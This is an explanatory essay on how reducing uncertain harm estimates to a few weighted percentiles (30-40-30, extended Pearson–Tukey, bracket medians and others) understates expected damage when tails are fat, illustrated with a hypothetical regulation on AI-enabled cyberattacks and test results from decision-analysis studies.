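# How discretizing uncertainty in AI risk cost-benefit models hides catastrophic tails

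## What a cost-benefit model needs from an uncertain quantity

Analysts use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a public measure is worth its cost. They convert the costs and benefits into money, and the measure passes if the benefits are larger. The benefits of a safety rule are the harms it prevents, and nobody knows in advance how large those harms would have been. Analysts therefore describe the harm with a probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible size of harm is. Many then replace the curve with about three representative values, each with its own probability, because a few numbers are easier to work with. Decision analysts call this discretization.

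Discretizing causes little error for many quantities, but it can cause large errors when rare, very large outcomes account for much of the average harm, as may be the case for some harms from AI misuse.

### A rule against AI misuse

Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that would make AI developers check the identity of anyone who uses their models to look for flaws in software. Compliance would cost a known $300 million a year, and the rule would halve the damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks, whatever its size. That damage is uncertain. The regulator's experts estimate a median of $100 million a year, with a 10% chance that it exceeds $1.3 billion and a 10% chance that it falls below $8 million. These numbers are illustrative.

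Published models of AI risk have much the same structure. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use expected harm as the basic measure for misuse. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the expected harm per success, then add up the results for all types. AI's contribution is the total with AI minus the total without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) argues that regulators could use such models to estimate expected harm and so decide where to set risk thresholds.

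### Percentiles, the median and the mean

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe probability using an enormous set of imaginary worlds like ours. The worlds differ only in the things we are uncertain about, and each possibility occurs as often as our evidence warrants. A 10% chance that damage exceeds $1.3 billion means that damage exceeds that amount in a tenth of those worlds.

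If the worlds are ordered from least to most damage, the damage 90% of the way along is the 90th percentile, or P90, and the damage at the halfway point is the median, or P50. The exceedance probability of a given amount of damage is the share of worlds with more damage than that. The mean, or expected value, is the total damage across all worlds divided by the number of worlds, and it is not necessarily a likely outcome.

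Making the worst world a hundred times worse raises the mean, which includes the damage in every world. It doesn't change P50, P90 or P95, because percentiles depend on the order of the worlds and the worst one is still last. A legal threshold also ignores how far the damage exceeds it. California's SB-53, as Anterola and colleagues summarise it, defines catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Incidents that cause $1.1 billion and $100 billion in damage both cross that line, but if they are equally likely, the second adds about ninety times as much to expected harm.

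In real data on cyberattacks, the median and the mean can be far apart. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports what businesses that had noticed a breach or attack estimated their most disruptive one cost. The median was £0, P75 was £200, P90 was £1,500 and P95 was £4,000. The survey does not give a mean, but the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), from a year earlier, gives a mean of £1,600 and a median of £0. If costs changed little between the two years, roughly nine in ten of these businesses had a cost below the mean.

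The department dropped the mean because costs are highly skewed and the sampling error is large. In the 2025 survey, one of the 425 charities reported a cost of £350,000, and the mean for charities rose to £3,240, from £460 the year before. The median was £0. The median is the better number for what a typical breach costs, but a cost-benefit model needs the mean, which is hard to measure when one respondent can multiply it by seven.

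### Why the test uses the mean

The simplest reason to use means instead of medians is that only means can be added across hazards. Take ten independent hazards, each with a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage in a year and otherwise causing none. The median damage from each is zero, so a regulator who used medians to evaluate a safeguard against each hazard separately would pay for none of them. Yet together the hazards cause an average of $1 billion of damage a year, and at least one of them causes damage in about two years out of three.

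Multiplying attempts, success probability and harm per success gives the expected total harm only if the figure for harm per success is a mean. IBM (2026) gives a global average of $4.99 million per data breach, which an analyst studying breaches at companies like those in IBM's sample could use directly. An analyst who used the UK survey's median of £0 would calculate zero harm, however many attacks succeeded.

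Another reason comes from the way governments price safety. US agencies ask what people pay to reduce small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to cut their own risk by 1 in 10,000, the group pays $7 million and avoids one death on average. Shulman and Thornley use that figure, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, to test a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion. After ten years of discounting at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, which still exceeds the package's cost.

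On their minimum estimate, the package prevents a global catastrophe in 1 world out of 1,000, so the median number of catastrophes it prevents is zero. Someone who decided by median benefit would never pay for protection against an unlikely disaster, however large.

One objection to using the mean is that averages make sense over many repeated decisions, and a catastrophe of this size would happen at most once. This weakens the argument from adding up somewhat. It weakens the argument from prices less, because people who buy smoke alarms also pay for a small reduction in the probability of a fire that most of them will never have. A regulator who dislikes large losses for their own sake will want to give the worst outcomes more weight than the mean does. This raises the measured benefit of a safety rule, so the rule is harder to pass if the regulator uses only the mean.

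In the running case, the choice between the median and the mean decides whether the rule passes. Half of the median damage is $50 million, and the rule costs $300 million, so it fails. If the damage follows a lognormal distribution that fits the experts' three figures, the mean is about $740 million. Half of that is $370 million, so the rule passes.

American agencies do their cost-benefit tests under Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget. In February 2025 the Office rescinded a 2023 revision and reinstated the 2003 version, which is now in force, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

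### Why analysts cut the curve down to a few values

In *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, Hammond and Bickel (2013) name assessment, analysis and explanation as the purposes of discretization. Analysts usually use three values, though five is fairly common. They try to choose values and probabilities that preserve the properties they care about, above all the mean and the spread.

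In practice, a model first needs estimates that experts can give. Few experts can draw a whole probability curve for next year's cyber damage, but most can answer a question such as "What figure would you expect damage to exceed only one year in ten?" The common rules for discretizing require only two or three such answers.

A decision tree splits each uncertain quantity into branches, one for each value it can take, and the analyst calculates the result of every path. With n values for each of k quantities, the tree has n to the power k paths. At three values each, the three-factor formula for one type of attack gives 27 paths, which fit on a page. But Anterola and colleagues also break the success probability into stages that an attacker has to get through in turn. With five stages, plus the number of attempts and the harm, one type of attack has seven uncertain quantities and 2,187 paths.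 Two such types have 14 quantities and almost 4.8 million paths. At five values each, the count would pass six billion, so analysts have a strong incentive to keep n small.

Explanation matters too, since a minister can follow a low, a middle and a high case. Here is the regulator's problem as a tree with three branches. It uses the 30-40-30 rule, one of two shortcuts that Hammond and Bickel describe as heavily used in the oil and gas industry:

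| Branch | Damage in a year | Probability | Damage × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (P10) | $7.7 million | 0.3 | $2.3 million |
| Middle (P50) | $100 million | 0.4 | $40 million |
| High (P90) | $1,298 million | 0.3 | $389 million |
| Expected value | | | $432 million |

Half of $432 million is $216 million, which is less than the $300 million cost, so the regulator now rejects the rule, even though the experts have not changed their minds. The high branch has a probability of 0.3, although damage reaches P90 in only one year out of ten. The extra weight is meant to account for damage worse than P90, but in this case it is far too small.

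### Fat tails

The tail of a distribution covers its rare, extreme values. Adult height has a thin tail. Nobody is three times as tall as average, and the tallest person in a city has no noticeable effect on its average height. In a fat tail, probability falls so slowly with size that rare extreme outcomes account for much of the expected value. Wealth has a fat tail, so one billionaire can raise a town's average wealth substantially.

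The lognormal is one of two distributions common in this subject. It describes a quantity whose natural logarithm follows the normal bell curve. It tends to arise when many independent uncertain factors are multiplied, so it is a natural first guess for harm calculated as attempts times success probability times harm per success. Its width depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. The regulator's experts have described annual damage as lognormal with a median of $100 million and a σ of 2. One standard deviation up or down means multiplying or dividing the median by about 7.4, so damage falls between $14 million and $740 million in roughly two years out of three.

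The mean of a lognormal is its median times e raised to the power σ²/2. With a σ of 1 the mean is 1.65 times the median, and with a σ of 2 it is 7.4 times the median, which is how the average here comes to $740 million. Damage stays below this average in 84 years out of 100. The tail share is the fraction of the expected value that comes from outcomes above a given percentile. Here the worst tenth of years, those above P90, account for 76% of the expected damage.

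The Pareto distribution has an even fatter tail. The probability that an incident exceeds size x is proportional to x to the power −α, where α is the tail index. Suppose the smallest incident costs $1 million. If α is 2, then 1 incident in 100 costs more than $10 million, 1 in 10,000 costs more than $100 million, and the mean is $2 million. If α is 1, those frequencies rise to 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Incidents between $1 million and $10 million then add $2.3 million to the mean, and every further tenfold range of cost adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite. It is also infinite for any α below 1.

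Strictly, a tail is fat only if probability falls as a power of size, as in the Pareto distribution. A lognormal's tail eventually falls faster than any power, and its mean is always finite. In practice, though, a lognormal with a large σ causes many of the same difficulties, and the broader sense of "fat tail" covers both.

The regulator cannot tell from the experts' three percentiles which kind of tail the damage has. With everything below P90 unchanged, the mean still depends on the worst tenth of years. If damage could never pass $2 billion, the mean would be at most $375 million, the three-branch tree's estimate of $432 million would be too high, and the regulator would be right to reject the rule. If the worst tenth followed a Pareto tail with an index of 1.2, the mean would be about $950 million and the rule would pass easily. The tree gives the same estimate in both cases because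 P10, P50 and P90 are identical. The next question is how much of the expected value an analyst loses by letting a single P90 or P95 value stand for everything beyond it.

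## Turning a distribution into a few weighted values

In the regulator's tree, the 30-40-30 rule used one value, P90, to represent all of the worst damage. Decision analysts have several other rules for reducing a distribution to a few weighted values. Some need only a few percentiles, which an expert can supply directly. Others need the whole distribution, because the analyst has to calculate averages from it.

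The rules are easiest to compare on a single curve, here a lognormal with a median of 1 and a σ of 1. Its mean is e to the power 0.5, or 1.649. P5 is 0.193, P10 is 0.278, P90 is 3.602 and P95 is 5.180. This curve is much milder than the regulator's damage estimate, which has a σ of 2. Bickel, Lake and Lehman (2011), in *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson's (Inaccurate) Mean*, use the same shape for the reserves in an oil prospect. Oil engineers often count percentiles from the top, so their P10 is the high value, but this does not change the results because the common rules weight both ends equally.

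### Rules that need only percentiles

Hammond and Bickel use the word "shortcut" for a rule whose percentiles and weights stay the same whatever the shape of the distribution. The steps are the same for all of them:

1. Ask the expert for the rule's percentiles, or read them off a curve.
2. Give each value the rule's weight, and treat the weight as a probability.
3. Multiply each value by its weight and add the results to get the mean, or use the values as branches in a decision tree.

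The usual weights make most sense on a normal distribution. A three-point approximation puts a weight w on each of the points d standard deviations above and below the median, and the rest on the median. The outer points balance, so the mean is right for any w. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 2wd². The true variance is 1 in these units, so w has to be 1/(2d²). P10 and P90 lie 1.28 standard deviations from the median, which gives each a weight of 0.304. P5 and P95 lie 1.645 away, which gives 0.185. These weights are much larger than the 10% or 5% chance of an outcome beyond each point, because each outer point also represents part of the curve between itself and the median.

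On a skewed distribution, the outer points are not equally far from the median. In the test case, P90 is 2.602 above the median of 1 and P10 is only 0.722 below it, so any rule that gives each of these percentiles a weight of w, and the median the rest, estimates the mean as 1 + 1.880w. A weight of 0.345 would give the correct mean. The two common rules use weights of 0.30 and 0.25, so both underestimate it.

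The **extended Pearson–Tukey** rule weights P5, P50 and P95 by 0.185, 0.630 and 0.185. Egon Pearson and John Tukey published it in 1965 as a formula for estimating a mean. They chose it after testing many candidates on 96 distributions from a system that Pearson's father, Karl, had devised to cover a wide range of shapes. According to Bickel and colleagues, it worked well except on highly skewed distributions. Pearson and Tukey gave a separate, more complicated formula for the standard deviation.

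Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, turned the formula into a full discretization by treating Pearson and Tukey's three weights as probabilities. Analysts at the time had one set of weights for the mean and a different formula for the variance. No single set of branches matched both, so neither was much use in a decision tree.

They argue for this by noting that if a loss always rises with the uncertain quantity, then P95 of the quantity produces P95 of the loss. The loss has its own distribution, so a formula that estimates means well for many shapes of distribution should also estimate the mean loss well. But this depends on the formula's accuracy, which is poor when the loss rises steeply enough to make its distribution highly skewed.

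In the test case, the rule gives 0.185 × 0.193 + 0.630 × 1 + 0.185 × 5.180 = 1.624, which is 1.5% too low. Keefer and Bodily recommend the rule for smooth, single-peaked distributions that are not extremely skewed. They call it imprudent to use any three-point rule on a distribution that looks highly skewed, even to estimate only the mean and variance.

**30-40-30.** Roy Swanson, a geologist at Exxon, proposed this rule in an internal memo in 1972. It estimates mean oil reserves from P10, P50 and P90 with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Megill, who first published the rule in a 1977 textbook on risk analysis, says Swanson found it by trial. Like Pearson and Tukey, Swanson seems to have meant it only as a formula for the mean. Keefer and Bodily again proposed using it as a full discretization. In the test case it gives a mean of 1.564, 5.1% too low.

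Megill warned against using the rule on highly skewed lognormals. Megill found that it understated the mean by about 10% for the modest skew typical of a single oil prospect, and by 45% for field sizes across a whole region, where a few giant fields hold much of the oil. Megill concluded that the rule "should not be applied to obtain the mean of play or basin assessments", which cover these larger areas.

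Hurst, Brown and Swanson (2000), in *Swanson's 30-40-30 rule*, offer a mathematical justification for the rule and call it a good approximation for modestly skewed distributions, focusing on the lognormal. Bickel and colleagues reply that it has no theoretical justification except for the normal distribution. The arithmetic mostly supports Bickel and colleagues. For a lognormal, the weight on each outer value that gives the right mean is 0.304 when σ is close to zero, 0.313 when σ is 0.5 and 0.345 when σ is 1, so a fixed weight of 0.3 is nearly right when σ is small and gets worse as σ grows.

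The petroleum consultant Peter Rose also defended the 30-40-30 rule by arguing that oil fields larger than the lognormal's top 1% are much rarer in nature than the curve implies, so analysts should cut the curve off at P99. In the test case, the top 1% of outcomes supplies 9% of the mean. Removing it lowers the true mean to 1.512, and the rule is then accurate, giving 1.506 on the shortened curve. Geology may justify this cut for oil companies, but an analyst who estimates damage needs a separate reason to believe that the worst 1% of cases cannot happen.

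Megill also argued that the rule's low estimates protect a company from uncertainty. That makes some sense for a buyer, who will pay too little for an oil field rather than too much. But when the rule is used to estimate harm, a low estimate makes a safety measure look less valuable than it is.

The **25-50-25** rule uses the same three percentiles with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. It comes from a method that Jim Matheson and colleagues developed at the Stanford Research Institute between the late 1960s and early 1970s. They split a distribution into a bottom quarter, a middle half and a top quarter, and represented each part by its mean. For a normal distribution, the means fall at P10.2, P50 and P89.8. The institute's analysts rounded these to P10, P50 and P90 and began using them for other distributions. Strategic Decisions Group, a consulting firm founded by members of the same team,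 then taught the shortcut to hundreds of oil and gas professionals.

The rule gives 1.470 in the test case, which is 10.8% too low. Peter McNamee and John Celona, two of the firm's consultants, described it in a 1990 textbook and gave it their names. They cautioned that it was only a first approximation for the early stages of an analysis and told readers to assess and discretize the distribution "more carefully later on!" Bickel and colleagues report that practitioners have largely forgotten this advice, and that some companies require either 25-50-25 or 30-40-30 in project valuations.

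Miller and Rice proposed a similar method in 1983, which weights P8.5, P50 and P91.5 by 0.248, 0.504 and 0.248. Its outer points are slightly further from the median, and it gives 1.545.

**Zaino–D'Errico.** This rule weights P4.2, P50 and P95.8 by 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. D'Errico and Zaino proposed it in 1988 while working on manufacturing tolerances. The weights come from matching two properties of a normal curve. Matching the variance requires 2wd² = 1, as before. The average fourth power of the distance from the mean, which depends more heavily on the tails, is 3 for a normal curve, so 2wd⁴ must equal 3. Dividing the second equation by the first gives d² = 3, and therefore w = 1/6. The outer points sit √3, or about 1.732, standard deviations from the median.

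In the test case those points are 0.177 and 5.652, and the estimate is 1.638, which is 0.6% too low. This method improves on Pearson–Tukey because its high point is further into the tail. The drawback is that an expert has to judge a value exceeded about one time in 24. Two 1980 studies cited by Hammond and Bickel found that people judge P10 and P90 more accurately than P5 and P95.

**Rules fitted to a type of distribution.** Hammond and Bickel searched for the percentiles and weights with the smallest average squared error in the mean, separately for quantities with limits at both ends, at one end or at neither. Damage can't fall below zero and may have no upper limit. For quantities with one limit, their best symmetric rule weights P4, P50 and P96 by 0.164, 0.672 and 0.164. It gives 1.645 in the test case, which is almost exactly right. For analysts who want to keep P10, P50 and P90, they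 suggest weights of 0.308, 0.384 and 0.308, which give 1.579. The error is still 4% because even the best weights for those percentiles have to suit many shapes of distribution at once.

**Bracket median.** This method splits the distribution into intervals of equal probability, called brackets, and represents each by its median. The medians are themselves percentiles, so the expert does not need to draw a whole curve:

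- With three brackets, the values are P16.7, P50 and P83.3, each with a weight of 1/3.
- With five brackets, the values are P10, P30, P50, P70 and P90, each with a weight of 1/5.

Each weight is the true probability of its bracket, so the weights don't have to be derived. Keefer and Bodily describe the five-bracket version as common in practice, but caution that using only a few brackets can cause substantial error in the mean.

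In the test case, the three-bracket version gives 1.337, which is 18.9% too low, and the five-bracket version gives 1.432, which is 13.1% too low. The top bracket causes 96% of the five-bracket error. The median of the worst fifth of outcomes is 3.602, but the mean is 4.641 because some outcomes are far above the median. That difference, multiplied by the bracket's weight of 0.2, is the top bracket's share of the error. The lower brackets are narrow enough that their medians and means are nearly equal.

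### Methods that need the whole distribution

**Bracket mean.** Matheson's original method avoids that error by using the mean of each bracket. Practitioners also call it equal areas, after the graphical way of doing it:

1. Draw the cumulative curve, with the possible values along the bottom and the probability of falling below each value up the side.
2. Divide the probability axis into brackets, usually the bottom 25%, the middle 50% and the top 25%.
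3. In each bracket, draw a vertical line and move it until the area between the line and the curve is the same on both sides. The line then marks the bracket's mean.
4. Give each mean its bracket's probability.

Bickel, who has taught the method, reports that people are good at finding the balancing points by eye. In the test case, the three bracket means are 0.310, 1.073 and 4.139. Weighted by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, they give 1.649, the exact mean, because the weighted average of the bracket means always equals the mean of the whole distribution.

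However, the drawing has to extend far enough to the right. If the axis stops at 10 and the analyst treats every larger outcome as 10, the top mean falls from 4.14 to 3.93 and the estimate drops by about 3%, even though only about 1% of outcomes are above 10. Where the axis stops could matter much more on a curve with a fatter tail.

The bracket-mean method also understates the spread, as Miller and Rice proved, because it replaces all the variation inside each bracket with a single value. The three means have a variance of 2.16, while the true variance is 4.67. This doesn't affect the mean loss if the model only multiplies damage by independent factors, but it does if loss rises faster than damage, because the mean loss then depends on the spread.

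**Gaussian quadrature.** This method chooses a few values and probabilities that exactly match the first few moments of the full distribution. A moment is the average of a power of the quantity, so the first moment is the mean and the second is the average of the square. The mathematics goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss in the nineteenth century, and Miller and Rice introduced it to decision analysis in 1983. With two points there are four numbers to choose, two values and two weights, which is enough to make the weights add to 1 and match the first three moments. In general, n points match the first 2n − 1 moments.

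For the test case, the two-point version works like this:

1. Calculate the moments. For a lognormal with median 1 and σ 1, moment number k is e to the power k²/2, so the first three are 1.649, 7.389 and 90.017.
2. Find the expression x² + ax + b that averages zero over the distribution, and still averages zero after multiplying it by x. This gives two equations, 7.389 + 1.649a + b = 0 and 90.017 + 7.389a + 1.649b = 0. The solution is a = −16.664 and b = 20.086.
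3. Solve x² − 16.664x + 20.086 = 0. The roots are 1.308 and 15.356, and these are the two values.
4. Choose the weight w on the higher value so that the mean is right: 1.308(1 − w) + 15.356w = 1.649. This gives w = 0.024, which leaves 0.976 for the lower value.
5. Check the third moment. The lower value contributes 0.976 × 1.308³ = 2.2 and the higher value contributes 87.8, for a total of 90.0.

Step 3 works because the two points are the roots of the expression, so its average over them is zero, the same as its average over the full distribution. Once the weights give the correct mean, the second and third moments must also be correct.

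The lower of the two values is above the median. The higher value, 15.4, has a weight of 2.4%, but the chance of an outcome above it is only 0.3%. A minister who read the two values as ordinary low and high cases would therefore misjudge the danger. Bickel and colleagues warn in general that matching moments does not justify reading exceedance probabilities off a discretized tree.

Adding a third point gives values of 1.22, 12.2 and 122, with weights of 0.961, 0.039 and about 1 in 100,000. The value of 122 adds only 0.001 to the mean. It is needed to match the fourth and fifth moments, which depend on outcomes so rare that few experts could say anything useful about them.

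Hammond and Bickel call Gaussian quadrature the gold standard for matching moments but note that it can be difficult to apply. Published tables cover common distributions such as the normal and the exponential, and other cases need software. The moments must be finite. For a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3 or less, the third moment is infinite, so the two-point version does not exist.

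Analysts often want to keep familiar percentiles and adjust the weights to match the moments. With P10, P50 and P90, this can be impossible. In the test case, the three values lie between 0.278 and 3.602. Any weights that give the correct mean of 1.649 produce a variance of at most 2.68, while the true variance is 4.67. Bickel and colleagues got around the problem for lognormals by using four values instead of three.

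The four values are P10, the most likely value, the median and P95, with weights of 0.436, 0.274, 0.017 and 0.272 when σ is 1. Matching both the mean and the variance requires giving P95 a weight more than five times the 5% chance of exceeding it.

Tanaka and Toda (2015), in *Discretizing Distributions with Exact Moments*, describe a method from their earlier paper that works for any set of values. It starts from provisional weights and changes them as little as possible to match the chosen moments. For example, if the five bracket medians each start with a weight of 0.2 and must have the correct mean of 1.649, the weights become 0.17, 0.17, 0.19, 0.20 and 0.27, with the largest change at P90. However, the analyst has to know the true mean before starting, and an expert who has supplied only percentiles has not provided it.

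Bickel and colleagues suggest a simpler repair for quantities known to be lognormal. The analyst applies the 30-40-30 rule to the quantity's logarithm, which is normal, and puts the resulting mean and variance into the formula for a lognormal's mean. In the test case, the logarithm's estimated variance is 0.985, and the formula gives a mean of 1.637, compared with 1.564 from applying the rule directly. The estimate improves because the lognormal assumption supplies the tail that the three percentiles leave out. If the real tail is fatter than a lognormal's, the estimate is still too low.

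### The results on one curve

| Rule | Values | Weights | Mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket median, three brackets | 0.380, 1, 2.631 | 1/3 each | 1.337 | −18.9% |
| Bracket median, five brackets | 0.278, 0.592, 1, 1.689, 3.602 | 1/5 each | 1.432 | −13.1% |
| 25-50-25 | 0.278, 1, 3.602 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 1.470 | −10.8% |
| 30-40-30 | 0.278, 1, 3.602 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 1.564 | −5.1% |
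| Extended Pearson–Tukey | 0.193, 1, 5.180 | 0.185, 0.630, 0.185 | 1.624 | −1.5% |
| Zaino–D'Errico | 0.177, 1, 5.652 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1.638 | −0.6% |
| Bracket mean, three brackets | 0.310, 1.073, 4.139 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 1.649 | 0 |
| Gaussian quadrature, two points | 1.308, 15.356 | 0.976, 0.024 | 1.649 | 0 |

Every shortcut underestimates the mean, and those that use values further into the tail have smaller errors. The 25-50-25 and 30-40-30 shortcuts use the same values, but the error for 25-50-25 is about twice as large, so the choice of weights alone changes the estimate by 6% of the true mean.

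A rule can also follow the curve closely and still get the mean wrong. Keefer and Bodily measured the largest vertical gap between each discretization's cumulative probabilities and the true ones. Whatever the distribution, the gap is 0.1 for the five-bracket median, 0.2 for 30-40-30 and 0.315 for extended Pearson–Tukey. The five-bracket median has the smallest gap of the three, yet it understates the mean the most in the test case. The gap depends on how much probability is misplaced, not on how large the outcomes are, so an error in the top tenth of the curve can never exceed 0.1, even if those outcomes supply most of the expected harm.

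## How accurate the rules proved in tests, and which distributions the tests left out

On the lognormal with a σ of 1, the rules' errors in the mean ranged from under 1% to almost 19%. A single curve can't show how a rule will do on others, so decision analysts have tested the rules on many curves. In most of these tests, the researcher takes a curve whose true mean and variance follow from a formula, reads off the exact percentiles a rule needs, applies the rule's weights, and compares the results with the true mean and variance. Repeating this across curves gives each rule an average error and a worst error.

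Both errors depend on which curves the researcher puts in the collection, and most collections have contained mild ones.

### Bell-shaped curves with a minimum and a maximum

Keefer and Bodily tested the rules on 78 beta distributions. A beta distribution lies between a fixed minimum and maximum, here 0 and 1, and two parameters, p and q, set its shape. Its mean is p/(p + q). Each parameter took 12 values between 2 and 60, with p never larger than q. The resulting curves have a single peak, and some are symmetric while others have a longer tail on the right. Keefer and Bodily chose the beta family because it covers many of the shapes that arise in practice.

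Extended Pearson–Tukey missed the mean of these curves by 0.02% on average and 0.07% at worst, and missed the variance by 0.46% on average. The 30-40-30 rule did nearly as well on the mean, with an average error of 0.05%, but missed the variance by 2.7% on average and 11% at worst. The five-bracket median missed the mean by 0.75% and the variance by 21.5%.

Some of the most popular methods of the time did far worse. Project planners estimated a mean with the PERT formula, which adds the minimum, the maximum and four times the most likely value, then divides by six. Its average error was 42%. A triangle drawn through the same three points had an average error of 95%. For example, the curve with p = 2 and q = 60 has a mean of 0.032 and a most likely value of 0.017, but the PERT formula gives a mean of 0.178 and the triangle gives 0.339. Both estimates are too high because the methods give substantial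 weight to the maximum of 1, although the chance of exceeding even 0.2 is about 2 in 100,000. Methods that rely on the extremes can therefore greatly overstate a mean, while the percentile rules tend to understate it when the tail is long.

Cost-benefit models usually multiply several uncertain quantities, and Keefer and Bodily also ran a first test of such products. They took 216 joint distributions of two related quantities, replaced each quantity with three values, and calculated the mean and variance of the product from the nine combinations. Pearson–Tukey's average error was 0.03% for the mean and 0.6% for the variance, compared with 0.13% and 4% for 30-40-30. They called these results preliminary and warned that errors accumulate when a model combines many quantities and grow if the model is far from linear.

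Extended Pearson–Tukey is well regarded because of these results. But every quantity tested had a maximum, and none of the distributions came close to the shape that the regulator's experts described.

### Tests that look beyond the mean

For a person who dislikes risk, the certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the person considers equally good. If an uncertain loss averages $1,000, its certainty equivalent might be a certain loss of $1,200. Estimating the certainty equivalent is a harder test for a rule than matching the mean and variance, because it depends on the whole distribution.

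In *Certainty Equivalents for Three-Point Discrete-Distribution Approximations*, Keefer (1994) applied that test to six three-point rules. The test was needed because some three-point approximations match the first several moments of a distribution exactly and still give poor certainty equivalents. The test set had 169 beta distributions, including the earlier 78, and four lognormals. Some of the new betas were J-shaped, with the most likely values at one end. According to Hammond and Bickel, Extended Pearson–Tukey had the smallest errors at several levels of risk aversion, including none.

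Keefer concluded that several of the rules are quite accurate, provided that the risk aversion and the distributions stay "within reasonable bounds". That condition matters for catastrophes because a regulator who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes relies on the part of the distribution that three percentiles describe least well.

Bickel and colleagues tested the 30-40-30 rule on the lognormal because oil companies apply the rule mainly to reserves, which they commonly treat as lognormal. They extended Megill's calculations from the mean to the variance. Where Megill had found that the rule underestimated the mean by about 10%, it underestimated the variance by about 80%. Where it underestimated the mean by 45%, it missed almost all of the variance.

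They also checked Rose's argument that the rule becomes accurate after an analyst cuts off the top 1% of the curve. Rose had supported it with one lognormal, on which the rule's mean was only 1.5% too low after the cut. The variance on that curve was 59% too low. On a somewhat more skewed lognormal with the same cut, the mean was 10% too low and the variance 77% too low. The cut helps, but Rose's example made the rule look more accurate than it is.

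An error in the variance can become an error in the expected value. Bickel and colleagues showed this by valuing an oil prospect with lognormal reserves and a σ of 1. When each barrel was worth the same, 25-50-25 understated the expected value by 11% and 30-40-30 by 5%. When value rose faster than size, as it would if large fixed costs consumed most of the value of a small field, those errors grew to 15% and 9%. Extended Pearson–Tukey's error rose from 1% to 4%, and the three-bracket mean's from zero to 4%. Damage could behave in the same way. If an attack on many hospitals at once costs more per hospital than an attack on one, because patients have nowhere else to go, then estimating total damage requires the right spread, as well as the right mean, for the number of hospitals attacked.

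Bickel and colleagues also compared the rules with Monte Carlo simulation, which averages many random draws from a distribution. They calculated how many draws a simulation needs to have a 95% chance of coming closer to the true mean than each rule does. For the lognormal with a σ of 1, it needs 560 draws for 25-50-25, about 2,500 for 30-40-30, about 29,500 for extended Pearson–Tukey and about 162,000 for Zaino–D'Errico.

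They take this as a reason to use good discretizations more often, especially when each run of a model is slow, as in an oil reservoir simulation. That reason is weaker for a formula that multiplies a few factors, because a computer can make a million draws in about a second. The number of draws needed to match a rule is high when the rule is accurate but also, as Bickel and colleagues note, when the distribution is hard to sample. A high number on a skewed curve is therefore weaker evidence for the rule than it seems.

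### A map of 2,800 shapes

By 2013, the published tests still covered a small part of the shapes a probability distribution can have. Hammond and Bickel set out to cover far more, using Karl Pearson's system of distributions.

Skewness and kurtosis determine the shape of a curve in Pearson's system. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is zero for a symmetric curve and positive if the longer tail is on the right. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the same deviation. It is 3 for a normal curve, but a few very distant outcomes can make it very large, because an outcome ten standard deviations from the mean counts 10,000 times as much as one that is one standard deviation away.

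Each shape is then a point on a graph of kurtosis against squared skewness. Kurtosis exceeds squared skewness by at least 1, so part of the graph is empty. Hammond and Bickel covered squared skewness from 0 to 4 and kurtosis up to 10, placing a point every 0.1 in each direction. This gave about 2,800 shapes, compared with 78 in 1983.

The map has three main regions. One contains beta distributions, which have a minimum and a maximum. Another contains beta prime distributions, which have a minimum but no maximum, like damage in a model that doesn't cap it. The third, which Pearson called Type IV, contains distributions with no limit at either end.

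For each region, Hammond and Bickel averaged the errors of the shortcuts and of the bracket methods. The table gives the bell-shaped betas and the beta primes:

| Rule | Bell-shaped beta: mean | Bell-shaped beta: variance | Beta prime: mean | Beta prime: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Pearson–Tukey | 0.066% | 1.1% | −0.1% | −4.5% |
| Zaino–D'Errico | 0.15% | 1.2% | −0.1% | −2.1% |
| 30-40-30 | 0.33% | 7.8% | −0.6% | −16.6% |
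| 25-50-25 | 2.3% | 20% | −4.2% | −29.8% |
| Bracket median, five brackets | 3.0% | 26% | −5.5% | −35.7% |
| Bracket median, three brackets | 5.1% | 40% | −8.7% | −50.4% |
| Bracket mean, five brackets | 0 | 13% | 0 | −18.5% |
| Bracket mean, three brackets | 0 | 22% | 0 | −27.1% |

The beta columns give the average size of the error, whatever its direction. The beta prime columns keep the sign and give the error in the mean as a percentage of one standard deviation.

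Hammond and Bickel found that the extended Pearson–Tukey rule had an average error of 0.066% on bell-shaped beta distributions, about three times the 0.020% that Keefer and Bodily had found for the same rule. The error was larger because Hammond and Bickel tested more of these distributions, and the rule was less accurate on the added ones.

On bell-shaped beta distributions, extended Pearson–Tukey and 30-40-30 slightly overstate the mean on average. On distributions with at least one unbounded end, all four rules tend to understate both the mean and the variance. The understatement is more worrying in a model of harm, because errors in the same direction do not cancel when the model adds up several types of attack.

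The errors also grow towards the skewed, high-kurtosis corner of the map. The 25-50-25 rule does well on the normal curve, which its inventors used to derive it, but its error in the mean grows quickly with skewness. At a squared skewness of 2 and a kurtosis of 5, near the middle of the map, its error in the variance is 25%, compared with about 10% for 30-40-30. Extended Pearson–Tukey and Zaino–D'Errico do better here too.

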